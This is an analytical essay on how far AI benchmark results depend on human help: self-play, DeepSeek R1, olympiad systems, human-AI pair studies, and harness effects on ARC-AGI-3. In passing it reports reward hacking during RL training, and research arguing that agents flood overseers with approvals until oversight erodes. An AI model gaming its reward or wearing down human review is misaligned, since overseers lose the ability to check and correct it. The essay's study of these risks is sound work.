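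Human games had given earlier programs a head start, but AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level without them. It also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to favor some that were new to professionals, but it didn't learn "ladders", a type of capture that beginners learn early, until late in training.

This is strong evidence against the substitute view of those games. It is weaker evidence for the route view, because it shows that the ability could develop without human games but leaves open how much those games contributed to it in the earlier programs. AlphaGo Zero also did not learn efficiently. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and the program needed about 160 times as many. By Chollet's measure, it replaced expert data with an enormous amount of its own experience.

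*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without adding knowledge of either game beyond its rules. The method was general in that it worked for three games, but a program trained on Go couldn't play chess.

### Mathematical reasoning without worked examples

The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program gets a reliable score for every game. The nearest equivalent for language models is a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a pre-trained model by reinforcement learning alone, without the usual demonstrations. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

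The model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct or its code passed the tests, and a second reward if it put the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers used the model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this after pre-training.

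DeepSeek put human input back into the training of R1, the model it meant people to use, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers then went back to the pre-trained model and tuned it on several thousand of these examples. This version scored only 59.0% on the AIME, and Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of examples. After further training, the finished R1 scored 79.8%. But it did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese olympiad, scoring 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%.

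The largest gains were in following instructions. On a test of this skill, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, the version tuned on the rewritten examples scored 71.7%, and the finished model scored 83.3%. In this case, human help improved the model's usability much more than its reasoning.

R1-Zero's ability to reason may still have depended on people. Its pre-training text contained 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues credit this text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then strengthen. They also found that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from systems that human raters had helped to train. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

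The method also depended on having a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. For tasks such as writing, which had no reliable check, it returned to human-annotated data. It also limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to a few hundred steps, because longer training against a reward model could lead to reward hacking.

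### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires contestants to write proofs, so graders can't check only the final answer. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and shogi. AlphaProof searches for proof steps much as AlphaZero searched for moves.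 But people had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's model Gemini, running in a mode called Deep Think, solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the official problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the students' time limit. In 2024, experts had translated the problems and then the proofs back, but Gemini worked without that help in 2025.

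But DeepMind's Gemini, which worked without translators, was a different kind of system from AlphaProof and had human help of its own. It had access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions, and its instructions contained general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart also thank 50 experts by name for providing data and evaluations. The olympiad's organisers confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine how the system had produced them.

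Nearly all of this resembles the coaching a contestant gets before the exam. The olympiad is a better example of the route view than Go because the experts' help moved from the exam to the preparation, and the score went up. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the experts and how much from a stronger underlying model, because DeepMind hasn't published results for the same system without the experts' data.

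The 2026 results went further. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social network RedNote scored all 42 points. Huawei announced the same score for its own system. Only seven of the 666 students achieved it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), RedNote said that the rules had banned hints, edits and any human choice between several solutions. These are the right conditions for an autonomous result, but the account of them comes from the company. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) adds that an investor, Deedy Das, tested four other leading models on the same problems and reported on LinkedIn that all of them got full marks, but these scores did not come from the official grading.

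### What people still supplied

An obvious objection is that all of these systems relied on people. People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a scoring method, and the knowledge that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. R1-Zero depended on human-written text and on questions with known answers, and Gemini had help from its 50 experts.

These inputs differ in how much of the solution they contain. The rules of Go don't include advice on good moves. The answer to the domino problem, 89, lets a program recognise a successful attempt but doesn't show how to count the coverings. But pre-training text includes worked solutions to many similar problems. The objection is therefore weak against AlphaGo Zero and much stronger against R1-Zero, whose starting model could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems.

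As with law students, a system's dependence on some help doesn't prove that it lacks an ability. But people also decide what these systems practise, and a system that improves only through exercises people choose depends on them to notice its weaknesses. Whether machines can set their own exercises therefore matters for general ability.

### Exercises that machines set themselves

Companies that build training tasks have to search for problems of the right difficulty. In board games, self-play makes that search unnecessary. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games however good it becomes.

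Mathematics has no opponent to supply new problems, so AlphaProof's developers began with about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a Gemini model to translate them into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal statements, about 80 for every original problem. A wrong translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check the result whether or not the statement matched the original problem.

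During the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them until it found a full solution. On the domino problem, a similar system might work on shorter strips, or a strip with one corner missing, and learn from those proofs before returning to the strip of length ten. Of the cases here, this comes closest to the learning on the job that Patel finds missing in current models, although it took days of computing and worked only where Lean could check the proofs.

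DeepSeek also had a model write part of the checking. It collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites whose official tests were not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated new tests. The researchers then filtered these tests using competitors' existing solutions, which were already known to be correct or incorrect. They discarded any test that a correct solution failed and kept those that exposed incorrect ones.

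In each of these cases, something outside the model could determine whether an answer was right: the rules of Go, Lean or a collection of past solutions. A model that sets itself the exercise of writing advertising copy would also have to grade the result, and its errors of taste would go into its training. The reward hacking that DeepSeek saw with learned reward models suggests this is a serious problem. Self-set exercises have therefore reduced the need for human help mainly in fields where answers are easy to check.

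### How much human data progress needs

Ryan Greenblatt believes that AI progress would not slow much even if companies bought far less human data. In 2026, after discussing the question with Patel, he estimated that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts write or label individual pieces of data. If it were 25% slower, three years of progress would take four. He doesn't derive this estimate from a model or an experiment, but he gives several reasons for it.

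The main argument concerns money. Greenblatt thinks direct spending on human data is fairly low and isn't growing very fast, compared with spending on researchers and especially on computing for experiments. He distinguishes making data from researching better ways to make it. Someone who designs a filter to select better web pages for training is doing research, and needs to understand almost nothing about the individual pages.

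Anthropic's accounts support him on the relative size of the spending, since $100 million is less than 1% of what the company was spending per year on computing for training, research and internal use in early 2026. His claim about growth looks more doubtful, because Mercor's sales were climbing steeply, and the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on training environments is ten times his limit. (Some of that sum would pay for software rather than for experts' time.)

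Human data may be essential even if it takes up a small share of the budget. But Greenblatt is discussing a limit on spending, and $100 million a year would still buy between 50,000 and 500,000 tasks at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each. DeepSeek used 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning questions to train R1, though most of these were simpler than the tasks laboratories buy today. A company under such a limit would presumably give up its least useful tasks first.

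Greenblatt also expects AI to take over much of the work. He argues that even fairly weak models can speed up data production, and that training environments have improved mainly because of better models and better research into building environments. AlphaProof's 80 million statements show how much data AI can produce in mathematics. Greenblatt gives no figures for other fields, where someone still has to make sure that the grader rewards good work.

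Another of his reasons is that most labelling requires decent general judgement but no more expertise than the model already has. This would explain why a person can usefully grade a model that knows more than they do. But it fits less well with what companies pay for. Mercor lists rates of up to $250 an hour for doctors, and a lab that needed only sensible graders could hire them for much less.

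His last reason is transfer, which is when a model improves at tasks that were not in its training. He says Anthropic doesn't appear to be hiring large numbers of mathematicians and cybersecurity experts to label data, yet its models are good at both subjects and still getting better. He concedes that the ability may carry over from labeled data in some other field.

In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue takes the same success in cybersecurity as evidence for the opposite view. He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to dedicated teams that collected specialised text, tasks and environments. Both accounts could be partly true. A computer can often check whether an attack on a test system has worked, so a small team could produce many cybersecurity tasks without hiring many experts to label them.

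Depue wants a data-collection project on the scale of Stargate, the huge programme to build data centres for OpenAI. He estimates that laboratories already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects the total to pass $100 billion by 2030. He argues that the internet was a one-time source of data, with only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, and that hard problems with checkable answers are running out too. Much of what people know from their work was never published. He believes that today's models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if they had equally good data.

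Depue also explains why spending on data might keep rising as models improve. A dataset that lets a system do 1% more of a job may be worth little when the system can do half the job, but a great deal when it takes the system from 99% to 100%. One reader of his essay replied that the companies holding this data have good reason to keep what gives them an edge rather than sell it, and that laboratories would do better to build models that learn on the job inside each company.

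Depue would count an economy automated in this way as a success, but he doesn't claim that it would need general intelligence. Chess programs showed that a machine can play superbly without it, and he expects machines to do software, mathematics and most other work without it too. If he is right, people will have to teach machines each new kind of work, which is close to what Patel argues. Greenblatt's position allows for more general ability, because models could do well in fields where people had taught them relatively little.

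A laboratory could test the disagreement by training two otherwise identical models, one with expert accounting data and one without, and repeating the comparison with each new generation. If transfer is as strong as Greenblatt thinks, the model without the data should do nearly as well at accounting, and the gap should shrink as models improve in other subjects. If Depue is right, the gap should stay large as long as the other model lacked the data.

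## The case for judging human and machine together

The partnership view holds that human help is a lasting part of a good system. On this view, training a model without expert accounting data would measure the wrong thing, because it would show how well the machine does without people.

### Licklider's symbiosis

The idea goes back to the early years of AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped for to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. In one case he spent several hours converting other researchers' measurements into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He wanted computers to convert and plot the data, while people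 set goals, formed hypotheses, judged results and handled situations too rare for anyone to have programmed a response.

He distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had meant to automate completely but in which people do whatever proved too hard to automate. The substitute view amounts to the claim that today's AI systems are semi-automatic in this sense.

Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most things. He described the partnership as a "fairly long interim" that might last 10 years or 500. A supporter of the route view could agree with all of this.

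### The partnership view today

The best-known current version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and object to treating it as a separate species. Their view of AI as normal technology is a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong, since a society may want people in control of work that machines could do better alone.

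In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan uses software engineering as his example (Narayanan, 2026). Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for the result. He argues that AI is reducing only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. He expects many professionals to become like crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting.

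People are still needed partly because AI is unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, and a company could then leave those tasks to it. But if it fails unpredictably on three attempts in ten, someone has to check everything. This is a good reason to keep people involved today. However, someone who holds the substitute view would say that the machine still lacks the ability to do tasks dependably, and Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will improve.

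For the longer term, he also argues that because AI is a tool, better AI makes the people who use it more capable too. He pictures a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks the people can win. He calls this goal "co-superintelligence" and concedes that it might become impossible in some distant future.

The physician Sean Koon (2025), in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, is more worried about the human in the pair. People reason hastily and have many biases, and they bring these weaknesses to any partnership. Koon therefore wants AI tools that improve the user's thinking. A tool might supply relevant facts, ways of weighing them and opposing arguments, but leave the conclusion to the person. This is a proposal for research, and Koon reports no trial of it.

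### How pairs compare with either partner alone

Narayanan's race depends on people adding something to what the machine would do by itself. Researchers have tested this by comparing the scores of the person alone, the machine alone and the pair. A pair shows *augmentation* if it outperforms the person alone, and *synergy* if it also outperforms the machine alone. The pair may give an answer that neither partner gave alone, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, so its score isn't simply a mixture of the other two.

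Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64) but worse than whichever partner did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

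Pairs showed synergy when the person was the better partner (+0.46) and lost most when the AI was better (−0.54). They also lost on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but there were too few results to rule out no gain.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the machine.

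A rough calculation, assuming that the person's mistakes and the machine's are unrelated, fits this explanation. With the hotel reviews, both are right in 0.55 × 0.73 = 40% of cases, and exactly one is right in 0.55 × 0.27 + 0.45 × 0.73 = 48%. To reach 69% overall, the person must choose correctly in about (69 − 40) / 48 = 60% of the cases where only one is right. Always following the machine would have been correct in 69% of those cases. With the birds, the same calculation gives 86%, which is far better than always following either partner. The true figures depend on how much the mistakes overlapped.

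The synergy test is strict in comparing each pair with its better partner, since an employer often doesn't know in advance which partner that will be. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, where a partnership could matter most.

Another limitation is that most of the experiments used systems that sort things into categories and came before today's leading language models, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns. There was some reason to expect better results from newer systems, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

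But when *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The other 91% can show only whether AI helps people, not whether adding a person improves on the AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

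In the new analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Licklider had proposed dividing work this way, but only three of the 106 earlier experiments did so in advance. In more than 95% of the earlier systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. The studies differ in many ways, so something other than the division of work could explain the better results. Still, supporters of the partnership view can fairly say that researchers have mostly tested a crude form of partnership.

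### Doctors, advertisers and lawyers

The order in which the partners work may also matter. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a study in which doctors used ChatGPT for diagnosis. The best results, better than those of doctors or ChatGPT alone, came when ChatGPT made the first diagnosis and a doctor gave a second opinion after seeing it. When the doctor went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone.

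The result in advertising was less encouraging. Business professors at New York University and Emory University compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, by experts with AI editing, and entirely by AI. The AI's advertisements did best, raising the click rate by 19% in an online trial, while AI editing made the experts' work less effective. The researchers didn't test the order that worked for the doctors, with AI producing the advertisement and an expert editing it. They also found that people were almost a third less likely to buy the product if they knew AI had made the advertisement. Human advertisers may therefore be valuable partly because customers prefer their work, and a more capable machine wouldn't change that.

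The company Vals AI compared legal research reports by lawyers, who could use digital search tools, with reports by AI. The lawyers scored 69%, ChatGPT 74% and the best specialised product 78%. These scores don't show how lawyers would have done with the same AI tools. At the law firm Quinn Emanuel, AI now writes first drafts and junior lawyers check them. Chris Kercher, a litigator there, told Kahn that the most experienced lawyers often get the most from AI because they can judge its answers quickly. That agrees with the finding that human-AI pairs gain when the human is strong, but it is one lawyer's impression.

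### When chess players stopped helping

Chess has a longer record of such partnerships than most professions. In advanced chess, each player may consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in 1998 and drew 3–3, both using the program Fritz 5, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website. The annual events in León, Spain, ended in 2002. These matches can't show whether people improved on the engines' play, because both sides had a person and an engine.

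Freestyle tournaments, which admitted people, engines and any combination of the two, were a better test. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one against teams that included grandmasters. They could hardly have won by knowing more chess than their opponents. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human's main job was to decide which program to follow when they disagreed. *The Rise and Fall* adds that skilled players made an engine look more deeply at particular moves and guided it through endgames that needed long-term planning.

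According to Marginal Revolution, by February 2024 engines had been too strong for this strategy for years. Choosing between engines had become useful again because the leading ones now worked on quite different principles, but a program did the choosing. The evidence therefore shows only that people stopped adding much sometime between 2005 and the early 2020s. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* tried to measure the difference from the moves themselves but left its results for later analysis. Freestyle teams also differed in their computers and preparation, so a team could have won because of better equipment.

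It is even harder to prove that people now add nothing. In correspondence chess, players can use engines and take days over a move. Top games mostly end in draws, so a person who improved slightly on the engine would have few chances to show it. A pair also does not have to do worse than its engine, since the person can play the engine's move every time.

The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, sees chess as an example of a general sequence. A machine at first cannot do a task, then does it better than most people, and later better than the best person. For a while, the best person working with the machine still does better than the machine alone, until human help no longer improves the result. Chess may have completed the sequence unusually early because it has fixed rules and a clear result for every game, which most jobs lack.

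### What a pair's success shows about the machine

Supporters of the substitute view can accept that a pair is useful and still ask what the machine contributed. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both hotel reviews and birds, but the pairs scored 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds. Anyone who saw only the pairs' scores would have thought the machine was much better at birds. Similarly, when a model solves the domino problem after a human hint, the result alone doesn't show how much the model contributed.

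Defenders of the route view can reply that a pair's success is weak evidence that human help will last, because a pair that beats the machine this year may lose to next year's machine, as the chess teams eventually did. Narayanan answers that people can move to work that machines do less well. He expects people to spend less time building things and more time evaluating them, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. This is plausible for work such as advertising copy. But the people on chess teams were also evaluating when they chose between conflicting engines, and a program took over that task.

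Some human contributions would remain useful however capable the machine became. A customer has to say what software she wants, and a company has to answer for what it releases. A generally intelligent machine could still need this kind of help, just as a lawyer has to ask how much risk a client will accept. The continuing need for such help therefore doesn't show that AGI is far away.

A hospital deciding how to diagnose patients should judge the doctor and the machine together, because patients benefit from the joint result. Someone who wants to know whether the machine has general intelligence also needs to know how it performs without human help.

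### How oversight weakens the overseer

Experiments with pairs usually measure how people perform on a set of tasks, not how they change over a year of working with AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the human partner gets worse over time. An agent repeatedly asks its user to approve actions, and produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them. The user starts approving without looking closely and gets less practice at the work itself, and so is poorly prepared to notice when something unusual goes wrong or to take over.

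The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. It is a serious problem for Licklider's division of labor, which left the rarest situations to people. It also affects Narayanan's race, because the people using AI may lose skill while the AI improves. If developers then train agents on careless approvals, they may reward whatever is easiest to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues support their position with other researchers' studies and users' own reports, and some of this evidence is preliminary. They don't measure how quickly oversight gets worse. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes many actions that the user has to follow. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out.

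They recommend that people regularly work without AI, and that they record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. The diagnosis study didn't test the second suggestion, though its results seem to conflict with it. Doctors did best after seeing ChatGPT's answer, but when they answered first, ChatGPT had the last word. The study didn't include doctors who wrote down a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's and then made the final decision themselves.

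Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may prefer systems that let them rely too much on AI. Keeping up skills also takes time. Narayanan tries to master a task before using AI for it and spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working. For staff to do the same, an employer would have to set aside a quarter of a 40-hour week.

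## How to measure the machine's share of an assisted result

Planting errors in an agent's output tests the human's contribution to an assisted result. The machine's contribution is harder to test, because human help can raise the joint score a lot without improving the machine. People can answer some questions themselves, choose among the machine's answers or give hints. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much each kind of help can raise the score.

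### Taking over the hard questions

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly. Its developer then lets it defer the 30 questions it is least certain about to an expert. The model would have got 10 of those right, so it keeps 60 correct answers. The expert gets 95% of the 30 right, or 28.5 on average, which raises the joint score to 88.5% even though the model has learned nothing.

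The model deserves some of the credit, because it chose well which questions to pass on. If it had picked 30 at random, it would have kept about 49 correct answers, and the joint score would have been 77.5%. So of the 18.5 points that deferral adds, 7.5 come from replacing the model with someone more accurate, and 11 come from the model's ability to identify questions it was likely to get wrong. The developer could also quote the model's accuracy on the questions it kept, which is 60 out of 70, or 86%. That figure is correct but leaves out the questions that were hardest for the model.

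In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tested deferral with real models on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and tend to write more when they get the answer wrong. A question went to the expert if the working passed a certain length. Alibaba's Qwen3 got 2.8% of all the questions wrong. When it deferred the 7.5% with the longest working, it got less than 1% of the rest wrong. The 38 or so deferred questions therefore included at least ten of its 14 mistakes, along with about 25 questions it had answered correctly.

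The error rate of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it deferred up to a fifth of the questions. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained it to reason. Reasoning length is therefore a useful sign of uncertainty in some models but not in others.

Reasoning models are also slow, and Qwen3 took about two minutes per question. Zellinger and Thomson therefore had a faster model, Llama 3.1, handle each question first. It estimated the probability that its own answer was right, then gave the answer, passed the question to the reasoning model, or sent it straight to the expert. When Llama dealt with 60% of the questions without the reasoning model, the average response time fell by nearly 40%, and with R1 the cost fell by 46%. The time savings were smaller than expected because the questions that reached the reasoning model were harder and took longer. Average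 accuracy on the questions the system answered itself fell from 96% to 91% with R1, and from 99% to 93% with Qwen3.

No expert answered any questions in these tests. Zellinger and Thomson assumed an expert who answers instantly and is always right, and they measured accuracy only on the questions the models did not defer. The results show how well the models sorted their own answers, but not how well a model and a person would do together. If a real expert spent five minutes on each deferred question and the system deferred one in five, the average response would take a minute longer, which is more time than Llama saved with Qwen3. Experts may also struggle with the same questions as the machine. In the invented exam, an expert who got only 70% of the 30 hard questions right would bring the joint score down to 81%.

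### Choosing among attempts

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and makes 20 independent attempts. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so an expert who can recognise a correct answer will find one about 88% of the time. An answer picked at random from the 20 would be right only 10% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how well the expert can tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, the 20 attempts contain 2 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. An expert who mistakes one wrong answer in ten for a correct one would accept 1.8 wrong answers for every 2 right ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers would be wrong. For some problems, a program can check the answers instead, as Lean does for formal proofs. The 88% would then be an autonomous result, because no person chose the answer.

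The calculation also wrongly assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results from SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol must have kept failing on many of the same tasks. In the extreme case, a model that always solves the same tenth of problems and never solves the others would still score 10% after 20 attempts, however good the expert was.

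### Giving a hint

For another invented example, suppose a problem has 16 plausible approaches and only one works. A model can carry out the right approach 80% of the time but chooses among the 16 at random, so it succeeds 1/16 × 80% = 5% of the time. If someone tells it which approach to use, it succeeds 80% of the time.

The transcript would contain pages of correct work by the model and one short sentence from a person, but that sentence multiplied the success rate by 16. It also contained very little information, since four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one approach from 16. The length of a hint is therefore a poor guide to its value. The 80% success rate with the hint shows that the model can carry out the approach, but not that it is unable to find the approach by itself.

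### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

People also help a model by writing its harness, the software around it, which can change a score as much as a hint can. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model had two very different scores on one benchmark.

The benchmark was the successor to Chollet's visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games need no language or outside knowledge, and people have solved all of them. The score accounts for how many actions a player uses compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the player solved 60% of the games.

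ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's best scores with two harnesses. Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which provides the same minimal interface for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it selected. It reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

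These two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. ARC Prize tested all six settings with both harnesses:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
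| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter added 36 to 80 points, depending on the setting, and made every run cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains why memory matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much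 text.

The adapter gave Astra no information about the games. It preserved the model's own earlier thinking, and human players could remember theirs too. This is a good argument for treating 99.9% as a fair measure of what Astra can work out in an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize also has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It lets the foundation compare companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. The foundation now reports both scores.

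OpenAI's launch table was less fair. It put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Astra had used OpenAI's harness, as a footnote explained, and Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI and ARC Prize also drew different conclusions about general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and called this a major milestone. But it did not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

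Other harnesses supply more than memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which makes a model check before its next move that any rule it proposes would explain everything it has seen so far. A person wrote that advice on how to investigate. Retrodict scored 99.9% in July, before Astra's release, and another harness, Tycho, scored 100% later that month. An entry from ARC Prize itself, which it describes as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", scored 95.3%. But a harness that gave a model memory and code tools scored only 5.2%, so extra software doesn't always help. These scores are mostly self-reported and come from public games that anyone can study before writing a harness. Astra's two scores came from games that are not public, so the people who wrote its harnesses had much less chance to build in the answers.

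### Tests that separate the two contributions

The most direct test is to remove the help and run the machine again. ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks, does this by giving AI systems different amounts of guidance. According to a press release from the Swedish company Unizen AI, the average score across 18 combinations of models and agents fell by 24 points, to about 27%, when they received only the objective and the data instead of the full method. Nearly half of their original score therefore depended on being told how to do the task.

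However, this test detects only the help that researchers remove. Unizen AI reports that, in a test it ran itself, its system scored about 80% with or without the guidance. The system never reads the guidance, and its developers had already built a separate mathematical model for each task, so the human method was in the software before the test began. Removing help can also take away something the machine needs to show what it can do, which was OpenAI's complaint about the official harness.

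The retest needs a fresh conversation, because a hint left in the old one still helps. It also needs several runs. In a quarter of comparisons, a model that succeeds half the time with or without a hint will succeed with it and fail without it, so someone who ran only one comparison could wrongly conclude that the hint made the difference.

When researchers can't rerun the work, they can at least count how often people stepped in. A count of zero is useful, but a higher count can mislead. In the example with 16 approaches, a user could reply "wrong, try again" after each failure. If the model tried a different approach each time, it would still succeed 80% of the time, after as many as 15 replies that contained no mathematics. A single hint would have the same effect, so the less informative help would have the higher count. Researchers should therefore also record what people told the machine.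 The rules of First Proof, a test on research problems in mathematics, restrict such input.

To measure selection, researchers can fix the number of attempts in advance and publish the result of each one. With one attempt per problem, the model in the selection example would score 10% instead of 88%. But a harness might make 20 attempts internally, choose the most common answer and present it as the result of one attempt. A limit on computing costs helps with this, and ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run. Researchers must also fix the list of problems, since a limit on attempts doesn't stop them from dropping the problems that the machine failed.

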